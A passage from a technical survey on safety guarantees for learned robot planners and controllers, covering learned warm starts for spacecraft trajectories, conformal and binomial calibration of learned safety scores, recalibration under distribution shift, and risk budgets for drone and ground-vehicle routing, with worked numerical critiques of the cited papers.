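A guarantee that comes from the optimiser holds only if the optimiser converges, and convergence can depend on what it minimises. When the language-conditioned planner started from the same drafts but minimised fuel alone, convergence in orbit fell to between 48% and 85%, because the trajectory that used the least fuel was often far from the draft.

One precaution is to reject a bad draft before the optimiser runs. In the 2024 study, Takubo and colleagues accepted a draft only if its fuel use was close to the requested amount and at most two time steps broke the safety constraint. Otherwise they used the conventional start. This reduced the worst loss from more than 1 to about 0.01 metres per second, but it also discarded some of the best drafts. They chose the limits after looking at results for the same test trajectories, so the filter may do less well on new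 ones. The optimiser can also still fail from the conventional start.

A spacecraft on a passively safe trajectory has a better fallback. If the optimiser fails to produce the next plan, the spacecraft can coast for an orbit, about an hour and a half, and try again. This works only if the model used to calculate the drift is right. The fallback may also be unavailable in the last few metres before a tumbling object, where passive safety can be lost and, according to the 2026 study, the spacecraft needs another way to avoid a collision. In that study's 300 test scenarios, the optimiser failed once with the best learned start and twice with the conventional one.

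Whether the optimiser can safely stop early depends on the formulation. In Guffanti and colleagues' problem, every solution of a convex approximation is outside the forbidden zone at each time step, so the program can stop after any round that has a solution. Astrobee's solver instead allows violations in early rounds and increases the penalty for them in later ones. The algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues print reports failure if this penalty exceeds a maximum, but if it runs out of iterations it returns its latest trajectory. The flight software may contain a further check, but without one a robot could execute a trajectory that still passes through an obstacle.

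In the tumbling-object study, stopping the optimiser at the first trajectory that met every constraint reduced the second stage to 1.22 seconds with the conventional start and 2.16 seconds with the learned one, so the network made planning slower. But one in a hundred of the conventional plans then used more than 12.2 units of control effort, compared with 1.6 for the learned start. The extra second is probably worth it on a spacecraft with little fuel to spare.

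A wrong model is harder to deal with, because the optimiser can converge without any sign of a problem. The tumbling-object study assumes exact knowledge of the object's mass, shape and spin, and the language-conditioned planner accounts for incomplete burns but not navigation errors. Gaussian or conformal margins help with such errors only if someone has modelled or measured them. On the space station, Astrobee drifted where its camera found few visual features, even when its planned trajectory was optimal. The team avoided those areas and had the robot abort and hand over to a human operator when it lost track of its position.

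### Removing constraints instead

*TransformerMPC* (Zinage, Khalil and Bakolas, 2024) uses learning in a riskier way, to predict which constraints the solver can ignore. The method is for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, applies the first action and plans again. One Transformer gives the solver a warm start, or initial guess. Another predicts which constraints will be active, meaning that the best plan will be exactly at their limits. The solver ignores the rest, and a final step checks its solution against all the original constraints. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 35 times.

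For convex problems, removing constraints that are predicted to be inactive is sound as long as the predictions are right, because the best plan stays the best without them. Zinage and colleagues apply the same argument to nonconvex problems, where it can fail. Suppose a cost function has two local minima, one at x = 1 with a cost of 1 and another at x = 3 with a cost of 0, and the constraint is x ≤ 2. The best allowed point is x = 1, where the constraint is inactive. If the solver removes the constraint, the best point becomes x = 3, which violates it.

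If a constraint is wrongly removed, the solver could plan a path through a wall, whereas a bad warm start leaves all the constraints in place. Safety therefore depends on the final check, which would catch such a path. After a failed check, the controller still needs an action. It can restore the missing constraints and solve again, but the slowest computations then come in the situations that the network misjudged, and the designer has to leave enough time for them in every control cycle.

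## Learned safety scores calibrated on sampled trajectories

A controller that has no time to replan can use a safety score computed in advance. One such score, the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, measures how close the system will come to failure from each state if it does everything possible to avoid failing. For systems with many state variables, designers usually have to approximate this function with a neural network. They then need to measure how often the network is wrong.

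### The value function

Let l(x) be the signed distance from a state x to the failure set, negative inside the set. For a given controller, let J(x) be the smallest value of l over the run that starts at x. The run is safe if J(x) is positive. The value function V(x) is the largest J(x) that any controller could achieve. The backward reachable tube is the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0, from which no sequence of actions prevents a failure.

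In the car-following example, l is the gap p. A car that closes at speed v and brakes at B uses up v²/(2B) of the gap before it stops closing, so

V = p − v²/(2B)

With B = 100 and v = 40, a gap of 11 gives V = 3, so the car can stop closing with a gap of 3 left. A gap of 7 gives V = −1, so a crash is unavoidable.

Few systems have such a simple formula. In discrete time, V satisfies

V(x) = min( l(x), max V(f(x, u)) )

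where the maximum is over all actions u. In words, the closest approach either happens now or lies ahead on the best continuation. In continuous time the condition becomes a partial differential equation, which standard programs solve on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with nine state variables needs 10^18 values.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables. For larger systems it uses DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the equation at sampled states. The network also provides a controller, which takes the action that raises the learned value fastest. But training leaves errors, so the network may give a positive value to a state from which its controller crashes.

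### Counting failures among sampled runs

Their previous method looked for the highest learned value among sampled states from which the controller fails, and kept only the states above it. A single bad state with a high learned value could therefore rule out most of the region. The new method accepts some failures:

1. Choose a level c, and let S be the set of states whose learned value is above c.
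2. Draw N states at random from S and simulate the learned controller from each.
3. Count the runs that enter the failure set. Call this number k.
4. Choose a confidence 1 − β and find the smallest δ for which

Σ C(N, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if each run fails with probability δ. If the true failure probability were higher than δ, so few failures would be even less likely. With confidence at least 1 − β, then, a random start in S leads to failure with probability at most δ. The bound holds however bad the network is, because a bad network simply produces more failures or a smaller S.

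Lin and Bansal derive this result using both scenario optimisation and split conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation solves a problem using a random sample of its constraints, and bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. Here the problem is to find the smallest number that is at least −J(x) for every sampled start except the k failures. Split conformal prediction uses −J(x) as the score and sets its error level to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which makes q the worst score among the successful runs. Both methods give the formula above, and Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem in general. Clopper and Pearson published the same formula in 1934 as an exact confidence bound for a proportion, so an engineer who only wants to certify a given set can use it without either theory.

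Their main example has three simulated cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer, which gives nine state variables. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ and no failures allowed in the sample, they certified 99.999% safety for a set of volume 0.56 (apparently as a share of the state space). Allowing failures increased the certified volume to 0.81 but lowered the safety level to 99.974%. The permitted failure probability is then 26 times as high, though they call this a small decrease in safety.

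For one set they counted 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, which gives 99.979% safety with 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to near-certainty (β = 10⁻¹⁶) lowers this only to about 99.97%, because there are millions of runs. A tiny β is useful when a designer tries many levels c and reports the best one. Trying a hundred levels can multiply the chance of a false bound by a hundred, which is harmless at 10⁻¹⁶ but serious at 5%.

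Lin and Bansal also correct the learned score to certify a larger set. They simulate the controller from many states and retrain the network to predict J, the result the controller achieves. They weight errors that overstate safety a thousand times as much as errors that understate it. The table gives the certified volume before and after the correction, for a failure probability of at most 0.01% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

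| System | State variables | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original score could not certify any set at this level. The correction does not change the controller, so the whole gain comes from a better prediction of where the controller works. All these runs were simulated without disturbances, and the bounds apply to the simulator.

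### How far one calibration set can mislead

The split conformal rule guarantees coverage on average over many calibration sets, but an engineer usually has only one. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 runs and wants a bound that holds for 99.9% of new runs. Since 0.999 × 1,001 = 999.999, which rounds up to 1,000, the bound is the 1,000th smallest score, which is the largest. The expected coverage is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9001%, just above the target.

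Let s be the score that exactly 99.9% of all runs stay below. If all 1,000 calibration runs score below s, the engineer's bound will have less than 99.9% coverage. This happens with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, even when the engineer follows the rule correctly. The shortfall is usually small, since 95% of calibration sets give at least 99.70% coverage, but even in those sets the failure probability can reach 0.3%, three times the target.

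For 95% confidence in the 99.9% figure, the engineer needs 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which means at least 2,995 runs. The binomial formula gives the same number for δ = 0.1%, β = 5% and no failures. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 runs. Lin and Bansal's 3,684,118 runs are exactly the number the formula gives for 99.999% safety at β = 10⁻¹⁶ with no failures.

### Deciding when a backup takes over

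A learned value function can also serve as the score in a safety filter. The filter scores the next state that the usual controller would reach and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to switch to a backup controller, which is learned together with the value function. Designers often choose this threshold by hand. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate it and then test the result separately.

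The calibration procedure sets the threshold by taking one random state from each of 10,000 runs, simulating the backup from there, and recording how far the learned value overstates the value the backup achieves. The split conformal rule turns these errors into a bound q, and the filter switches to the backup when the learned value falls to q or below. With α = 6%, the bound holds for 94% of states like those in the calibration data. α is an error rate for the score at a single state and does not limit the probability of a crash during a run.

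To bound the failure probability of the finished system, they run it from new random starts, count the failures and apply the same binomial bound as Lin and Bansal. The bound holds even if the calibration of the switch was slightly off, because the runs use the filter as deployed.

In the simulated test, a car has to pass a slower car while avoiding an oncoming one. The usual controller doesn't account for either of the other cars, and it collides or leaves the road in 46% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested each filter in 50 runs.

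| Network | Switching threshold q | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The filters that switched earliest failed most often. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that an early switch puts the backup into states it rarely encountered in training, where it took over only when danger was close. A large q is also a sign of an inaccurate network, which probably has a worse backup, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a designer cannot assume that raising a switching threshold makes the system safer.

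Another filter combines all five networks. It lets the usual controller continue if any one network gives the next state a positive value after subtracting that network's own q, so the result depends on the most optimistic network. If each of the five bounds can fail with probability 6%, the chance that they all hold may be as low as 70%. When the combined filter chose the best backup afresh at each step, it failed in two of 50 test runs (4%), against one for the best single network, so the difference means little. Two failures in 50 runs support only an upper bound of about 12% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence.

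### Conformal barrier functions

*CP-NCBF*, by Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), checks the conditions on a barrier function at random states, rather than over every box of a region as a verifier can.

A network h should be at least zero on states the designer has marked as safe and negative on states marked as unsafe, and the filter's action should keep h from falling too fast in every state. The score of a state is its largest violation of these conditions. Tayal and colleagues train the network, draw random states and compute the bound q on their scores. If q is positive, they retrain with a safety margin of that size and test again. They repeat this until q is at most zero or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

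Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a ground vehicle (three state variables), a flying vehicle that had to stay inside a fence (six), and a four-legged robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle (eight). For the ground vehicle, the version with a 99.9% safety target certified a larger safe set than a method that checks a dense grid and limits how fast the network's output can change. The grid method could not handle the other two systems. For the flying vehicle, raising the target from 99.5% to 99.9% shrank the safe set. They report that the measured safety rates were close to the targets on all three systems.

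However, the theorem covers a single random state, not a whole run. A barrier function keeps the system safe only if the conditions hold at every state along the way. If 0.1% of states violate them, the chance of meeting a violation grows with the length of the run. The rate of growth is unknown because the states along a run are not independent draws, and a violation need not cause a crash. One reason to expect many violations is that a filter tends to act near the edge of the safe set, a thin layer that random sampling rarely hits and where the condition on the rate of fall matters most. Simulating whole runs and counting the crashes, as Lin and Bansal do, avoids this problem.

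### A new controller changes the data

Choosing a margin from calibration data changes the controller, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. This problem affects both the filter with the early switch and a planner with widened margins.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a calibrated safety filter makes a safe system fail every time. A cart moves along a line with a drop at x = 0. In the designer's model, a positive command moves the cart away from the drop, but on the real cart it does the opposite. During calibration the cart receives a constant command of −0.3, which moves the real cart away from the drop, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34. The designer then adds a barrier filter designed to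 tolerate errors of up to 1.34. To keep the cart safe in the model, the filter gives a strong positive command, which sends the real cart over the edge in less than a second from every start. Nobody would deploy a model this wrong, but the calibration does not detect the problem.

A remedy comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the controller in small steps and add an allowance for the effect of each step. Let r be the current margin and q the bound calculated from runs with the current controller. Let λ be the gain, an upper limit on how much the error in any run can grow for each unit of change in the margin. The new margin r′ is the smallest number that satisfies

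r′ ≥ q + λ|r′ − r|

The last term is the shift that the method tolerates. In a test with six simulated quadcopters, the first margin was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and λ was 0.6. The rule gives r′ = (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. This new margin allows for the other quadcopters straying about 2.5 metres further from their predicted paths in response to the new behaviour. The next round used new runs and a smaller step, and by the fifth round the margin was 1.02 metres.

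If q is larger than r, the margin has to grow, which works only if λ < 1. Otherwise each extra metre of margin may add a metre or more of error, so the margin may never be large enough to cover it. Guaranteed convergence needs the stronger condition λ < 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance to the final margin by at most 2λ/(1 − λ), apart from sampling error. This factor is 0.22 for λ = 0.1 but 0.86 for λ = 0.3, in which case the final margin may differ from its ideal value by ten times the sampling error in q. The quadcopter test had λ = 0.6, which doesn't meet the convergence condition, but its margin still settled.

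Each round gives a bound on the failure probability, with confidence taken over that round's calibration data. The method's main attraction is that this bound is available before convergence. But the confidence applies to each round separately. At 95% confidence per round, the error probabilities for 20 successive rounds add up to 100%, so this sum guarantees no confidence that all 20 bounds hold.

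The 2026 paper applies the rule to errors in the model of the robot itself. In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, 200 calibration runs per round and λ = 0.3, the margin settled at 2.38 after about two rounds. The model error then stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. The figure was 66.8% with a single calibration and 87.2% with recalibration but no allowance. None of the three methods caused a collision, so the experiment shows that the allowance keeps the error bound valid but not that it prevents crashes. The 99.8% also suggests that the method is much more conservative than necessary. To get 95% confidence from 200 runs, it uses a simple inequality that permits only two scores above the bound, whereas the exact binomial formula would permit about twelve.

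The weak point is λ, the product of a bound on how much the controller changes with the margin and a bound on how much the error changes with the controller. The second bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, so a proven λ is likely to exceed 1 for long runs. The designer can instead estimate λ from data, but with less confidence.

### People who react to the robot

Even a perfect model of the robot does not help when people are nearby, because pedestrians may change how they walk in response to its driving. In the 2025 paper, a simulated car must stay at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches. The car's predictor does not account for this reaction, so the margin has to cover it. With 1,000 runs per round and the allowance for shift, the margin settled near 0.78, and at least 90% of pedestrians stayed within it throughout. When Mirzaeedodangeh and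 colleagues recalibrated without the allowance, almost no pedestrians stayed within the margin in the early rounds. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54, and almost no pedestrians stayed within that either.

The theorem requires that a small change in the car's plan changes the pedestrian's path only a little. This is plausible for a pedestrian who is already walking and veers aside, but much less so for one at the kerb who is deciding whether to cross. If the car is slightly slower, that pedestrian may cross instead of waiting, and no finite λ bounds such a jump.

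*Who Moved My Distribution?*, by Binny and Dixit (2025), also recalibrates in rounds but adds no allowance for the next shift. Each round moves the margin most of the way to the newly calculated value, and the process stops when that value barely changes. It converges if a change in the distribution of runs leads, through the new margin, to a smaller change in the next distribution (a contraction). This condition corresponds to a gain below 1, which is a weaker requirement than λ < 1/3, but the safety guarantee holds only at the fixed point, not in the rounds before it.

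Binny and Dixit simulated two and three vehicles crossing each other's paths. Only one vehicle used a calibrated margin in the two-vehicle simulations, but all three did in the three-vehicle ones. "Outside the margin" is the share of predictions that missed the true position by more than the calibrated bound. The target was at most 15% for two vehicles and 10% for three. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

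| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Outside the margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | Once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | In rounds | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | In rounds, retraining the predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | In rounds | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | In rounds, retraining the predictor | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

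The shift can go in either direction. With two vehicles, a single calibration made the margin so wide that vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and with three it made the margin far too narrow. Recalibrating in rounds brought the error rate much closer to the target, but with three vehicles it stayed slightly too high unless the predictor was also retrained. The margins in the three-vehicle case began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point. The fixed point was unstable, so a small change between rounds does not prove that recalibration has converged.

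A designer with a good simulator can avoid these conditions by freezing the controller and counting failures in new runs, as Tabbara and colleagues do. Any later change to the controller requires a new count. Repeating the count is easy in simulation, but on a real street it would have to use each new controller's first runs, and only the method that allows for shift offers a guarantee for those runs.

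### Which starts fail

Even a correctly measured failure rate is an average over starting states, so the rate can be much higher for some arrangements of cars. Suppose a designer certifies the three-car system at a failure probability of 0.01%, and the third car starts between the other two in 1% of the sampled states. If every failure comes from that arrangement, its failure probability could be as high as 1%. Lin and Bansal found that their correction changed the safe set most when one car was between the others, and suggest that the original score was less accurate there. The failure rate under uniform sampling is also a poor estimate of the rate in traffic, where some arrangements are common and others never occur.

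The designer can divide the starts into groups and certify each one separately, but this takes many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% in every one of ten groups, the designer needs 5,296 runs without a failure in each group, or 52,960 in total. Certifying all the starts as a single group would take 2,995. Each group's bound still applies only to the average failure probability over the starts in that group.

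If the system is deterministic and its initial state is known exactly, the designer can do better by simulating that one run before the machine moves. This check is only as accurate as the simulator, and it does not work when the outcome depends on other people's decisions.

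## Route planning for drones and vehicles: spending a fixed risk budget

A drone that surveys a large area usually needs more than one battery charge. A ground vehicle can follow it along the roads and recharge it, but then someone has to plan the order of the drone's stops and where the two vehicles meet. The number of possible routes grows so fast with the number of stops that exact solvers become too slow on large maps, whereas a trained Transformer can produce a route in seconds. The drone may run out of energy on any leg of the route, so a useful guarantee has to cover the whole mission.

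### Building a route stop by stop

Mondal, Ramasamy and colleagues (2025), in *How to Coordinate UAVs and UGVs for Efficient Mission Planning?*, describe a typical planner for drones (UAVs) and ground vehicles (UGVs). It plans the drone's route in four steps:

1. An encoder with three attention layers turns each point on the map into a vector, using its coordinates and a marker for whether the drone can recharge there.
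2. A decoder combines these vectors with the drone's position, its remaining charge and the list of visited points. It gives each possible next action a score between −10 and 10.
3. The program replaces the score of every forbidden action with −∞, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The program picks an action, updates the position and the charge, and returns to step 2 until the drone has visited every point.

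The third step, masking, sets the score of each disallowed action to −∞. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the program can never pick a masked action, whatever the network has learned. The mask removes points the drone has already visited, points it cannot reach, and points from which it could not get to a recharging stop. Suppose the drone has enough charge for 10 km, a point is 6 km away, and the nearest recharging stop is 5 km from that point. The drone would arrive with only 4 km of charge left, too little to reach the stop, so the mask removes the point.

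The last rule guarantees that the drone never runs out of energy. If the drone can reach a recharging stop now, the mask allows only actions that keep a stop within reach, and each recharge fills the battery. The guarantee holds even if the network is untrained. However, an untrained network might send the drone back and forth between recharging stops forever, because the mask doesn't ensure that the drone finishes the mission.

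The guarantee also assumes that the program's figure for the energy each leg takes is exact. In Mondal and colleagues' simulations, points lie up to 7 km from a place on the road, and a 14 km round trip uses about 97% of the battery. The mask allows this trip, but a wind that raised consumption by 4% would drain the battery before the drone got back.

Other planners use the same loop but make different choices at each step. *RouteFormer* (Youssef, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) plans searches of whole areas. Its decoder picks the next area, then the corner where the drone enters, then the search pattern, which determines where the drone exits. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) presents a framework for field deployment whose planner also masks infeasible actions at every step.

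### When the mask is too hard to compute

For energy, the mask needs to check only one stop ahead, because recharging resets the battery. Deadlines are harder because nothing resets the clock. Suppose customer A accepts deliveries until time 10 and customer B until time 4, and every trip takes 3. A van that starts at time 0 and visits A first reaches B at time 6, which is too late. A mask that checks only the next stop would still allow the van to visit A first. An exact mask would require checking whether the van can visit all the remaining customers on time in some order, and *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is NP-hard.

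The table shows how often learned and classic solvers failed to find a route that met every deadline in tests on 10,000 difficult problems of this kind. POMO is a widely used Transformer that builds routes stop by stop, NeuOpt is a network that improves complete routes, and LKH-3 is a classic solver designed by hand.

| Solver | Failed, 50 stops | Failed, 100 stops | Total time, 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
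| POMO | 100% | 100% | 14 s |
| POMO, trained with a penalty for lateness | 37.3% | 38.2% | 14 s |
| The same with an approximate mask, best of 10 routes | 1.9% | 4.5% | 4.7 min |
| NeuOpt, 5,000 steps | 0.02% | 0.02% | 30 min |
| Construct-and-Refine, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.02% | 2.4 min |
| LKH-3, 100 trials | 11.9% | 31.1% | 27 min |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 0.13% | 1.4 days |

In Construct-and-Refine, Bi and colleagues' own method, one part of the network builds several different routes, which may miss some deadlines. A second part repairs the most promising ones in a few steps, for example by cutting a route in several places and reconnecting the pieces. The two parts share an encoder and train together, and the first part learns to imitate the repaired routes. Joint training matters a great deal, because when Bi and colleagues trained a similar repair network on the output of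 a fixed construction network, 2.6% of the 50-stop problems still had no valid route.

These failure rates measure how often planning fails, not how often a vehicle misses a deadline. A program can check a finished route by adding up the travel times and reject it if it breaks a constraint. Finding no failures in 10,000 test problems supports an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, but only for problems drawn in the same way. When Bi and colleagues trained Construct-and-Refine on loose time windows and tested it on tight ones, it failed on 3.5% of 100-stop problems, while the network with the approximate mask failed on 31%.

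Even a mask that is easy to compute can be too strict for training. In a problem that combined time windows with limits on load and route length, masking ruled out more than 60% of the stops. When Bi and colleagues relaxed the mask, the same network's routes went from 7.0% longer than a classic solver's to 1.6% shorter. All of its routes in the test still met the constraints.

Few learned planners handle constraints this explicitly. In *Transformer-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Luong, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey work on communication networks, including routing and drone control. They find that most methods meant to respect constraints penalize violations during training but do not guarantee a feasible result. They call for verifiable safety bounds and methods that adapt to risk during operation.

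### Random energy use

When energy use is random, no mask can guarantee that the drone gets back unless the energy used on each leg has a hard limit. The planner can still limit the probability of failure. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) does this for a drone and a ground vehicle whose stops are in a fixed order. After each stop, the planner chooses whether the drone flies on or meets the ground vehicle to recharge, and at which of two speeds it flies.

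The chance constraint requires the probability of running out of charge to be at most δ. Shi and colleagues add a failure state and count entries into it. The drone can enter this state only once, so the expected number of entries equals the failure probability. This turns the chance constraint into a limit on an expected count, which a linear program can handle. Its variables y(s, a) are the expected number of times the drone takes action a in state s. The program minimises expected travel time subject to this limit, and the drone then picks each action in state s with probability proportional to y(s, a).

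| Risk threshold δ (failure probability) | Measured failure rate | Average number of recharges | Average time of successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00975 | 8.5 | 11,330 s |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 6.4 | 10,418 s |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 6.3 | 10,404 s |

The measured rates closely match the thresholds because the optimiser uses nearly all the risk it is allowed, choosing between actions at random if necessary. Sampling error easily explains the measured rate of 0.201. In one example, the drone has 20% of its charge left, and flying on would lead to failure at least a fifth of the time. With δ = 0.01, the policy recharges with probability 0.997 and otherwise flies on.

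Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 saves only 14 seconds on a successful mission of nearly three hours, yet half of all missions fail. The probable reason is that the formulation stops counting time when the drone fails, so a crash reduces the expected travel time. For a similar reason, Schmid and colleagues' simulated delivery robot abandoned deliveries to save energy.

The linear program takes about a second to solve, but computing the transition probabilities and building the program takes about 15 minutes for 54,000 states, which is too slow for replanning in flight.

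### Dividing the risk between tours

A faster approach gives each part of the mission its own share of the risk. Call each flight between two recharges a tour, and let Aᵢ be the event that the drone runs out of energy on tour i. The union bound is

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ)

A mission's failure probability is at most the sum of its tours' failure probabilities, because the sum counts every failed mission at least once. This bound holds even if the tours are not independent. With a 5% risk threshold for a mission of four tours, the planner can allow each tour a 1.25% chance of failure. If the tours are independent, the mission's exact failure probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), which allows 1.27% each, so assuming independence gains very little.

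Suppose the planner revises later tours as the mission goes on. Let rᵢ be the risk of tour i, calculated just before take-off from everything known by then, with rᵢ = 0 if the drone has already failed. The mission's failure probability is the expected value of r₁ + … + rₘ. If the planner never lets this sum exceed 5%, the failure probability is at most 5%, however often the plan changes.

The planner can therefore reallocate unused risk. If it allowed 1.25% for the first tour but chose one with a risk of only 0.5%, the remaining 0.75% is available for later tours. The 0.5% still counts against the budget even if the drone returns safely, because the drone took that risk.

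| Rule | Tour 1 | Tour 2 | Tour 3 | Tour 4 | Bound for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Unused risk reallocated | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Fresh allowance for every tour | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 18.5% |

In the last row, the chance of surviving all four tours may be as low as 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. An operator could easily make this mistake, because each tour alone stays within the 5% threshold.

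The planner can also change the route during a tour. The bound still holds if the new plan is no riskier from that point on than the plan it replaces.

### PRO-SPECT

Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, use a risk budget to plan for one drone and one ground vehicle. The ground vehicle releases the drone at one place and collects it at another. A tour fails if either the drone's flight or the ground vehicle's drive to the collection point takes longer than the drone can stay in the air. The user chooses a risk threshold p for the failure probability of the whole mission. The algorithm then works as follows:

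1. Find a short route through all the points, using average flight times. This fixes the order of the visits.
2. For any stretch of this route that could form a tour, and any choice of release and collection points, add up the means and variances of the travel times. Treat each total as Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of staying within the flight limit L is then Φ((L − μ)/σ). Multiply the results for the two vehicles to get the tour's success probability.
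3. Find the safest way to divide the route into m tours, starting with m = 1. Dynamic programming does this efficiently by adding one more tour to the best divisions into m − 1 tours.
4. If the product of the tours' success probabilities is at least 1 − p, return the plan. Otherwise increase m by one and repeat step 3. If even one tour per point is too risky, report that there is no plan.

Suppose the limit is 600 seconds and the drone's time on each tour has a mean of 540 seconds and a standard deviation of 25. Each tour then fails with probability 0.8%, if the ground vehicle is never late. Six such tours have a combined risk of 4.8%, which is below a 5% threshold, but seven exceed it at 5.6%. The algorithm would then try eight shorter tours, each with more time to spare.

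Fowler and colleagues simulated missions with 25 to 100 points. Between 0.6% and 1.8% of missions failed with a risk threshold of 10%, and between 3% and 11% failed with a threshold of 50%. The failure rates were well below the thresholds because the algorithm searches for the safest plan with the fewest tours rather than using the full risk budget. Planning for 100 points took about 47 minutes, or five and a half minutes when run in parallel.

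They also tested RSPECT, an earlier planner that reserves a fixed part of the flight time as a margin. With the margin set for a 1% threshold, it failed in at most 0.13% of missions and planned for 100 points in half a second, but its missions took up to 7% longer. With the margin set for a 50% threshold, it failed in 90% of the 100-point missions. A generous fixed margin can therefore be adequate, but it does not adjust to the number of tours.

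**Replanning.** PRO-SPECT can replan the next few tours during the mission. The allowance for the replanned tours is

1 − (1 − p)/(product of the success probabilities of the tours after them)

Fowler and colleagues state that this preserves the bound for the mission, but the formula leaves out the tours already flown, so it only limits the risk from each replanning onwards. Suppose four equally risky tours share a risk threshold of 5%. After two of them, about 2.5% should remain for the other two, but the formula allows 5%, which brings the total to 7.4%. If the drone replans before every tour and each time assigns nearly all the allowance to the next one, the total approaches 18.5%. To preserve the original bound, the product should also include the success probabilities of the completed tours.

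This flaw did not appear in the simulations, where replanning after every point reduced the failure rate to 0–0.4% with a threshold of 10%. Replanning usually makes a mission safer because the drone can end a tour early when it is running late.

**Assumptions about travel times.** The Gaussian calculation can be badly wrong when delays are rare and long. Suppose the ground vehicle's drive takes 500 seconds, except that one time in a hundred a closed gate makes it 700. The mean is 502 seconds and the standard deviation about 20, so the formula gives a chance of less than one in a million that the drive exceeds 600 seconds, when the true chance is 1%. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a risk threshold small enough for the Gaussian formula to overestimate the true risk, which in this example would be about 10⁻²³.

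The theorem also requires independent travel times, which wind can easily violate. Fowler and colleagues suggest that positively correlated delays would tend to make their estimate conservative, but within a tour, correlation normally raises the risk above the estimate. Suppose a tour has nine legs, each with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and a total mean of 500 seconds. If the legs are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the chance of exceeding 600 seconds is 0.04%. If the same wind delays all the legs equally, the standard deviation is 90 seconds and the chance is 13%. The union bound still lets the planner add the risks of different tours, but each of those risks has to be right. In a more detailed simulation with correlated wind, one of ten missions failed. That equals the 10% threshold, but one failure in ten is also consistent with a true failure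 probability of up to 39%.

### Could a Transformer router have such a bound?

No one seems to have published a Transformer router with a proven bound on a mission's failure probability. *Risk-Aware Energy-Constrained UAV-UGV Cooperative Routing using Attention-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, training a router for a chosen risk threshold under random wind. Each failure adds a penalty to the training loss, and the penalty grows while the failure rate exceeds the threshold.

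On maps of the sizes used in training, the measured failure rates were 1–5% for a threshold of 5%, and 4–9% for a threshold of 10%. On larger maps, the rates rose to 6–7% and 11–12% when the program chose the best of 10,240 sampled routes. The excess could be chance, since a true risk of 5% would produce a measured rate of 7% or more about one time in ten in 256 test missions, the number used for the smaller maps. But the rates on the larger maps were only 3–4% and 5–6% when the program took the most probable action at each step. Choosing the fastest of thousands of routes may well favor routes that recharge too little.

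Even if training met the threshold exactly, it would limit only the average over maps. The threshold is also built into the trained weights, whereas some other Transformer policies take a cost target as input.

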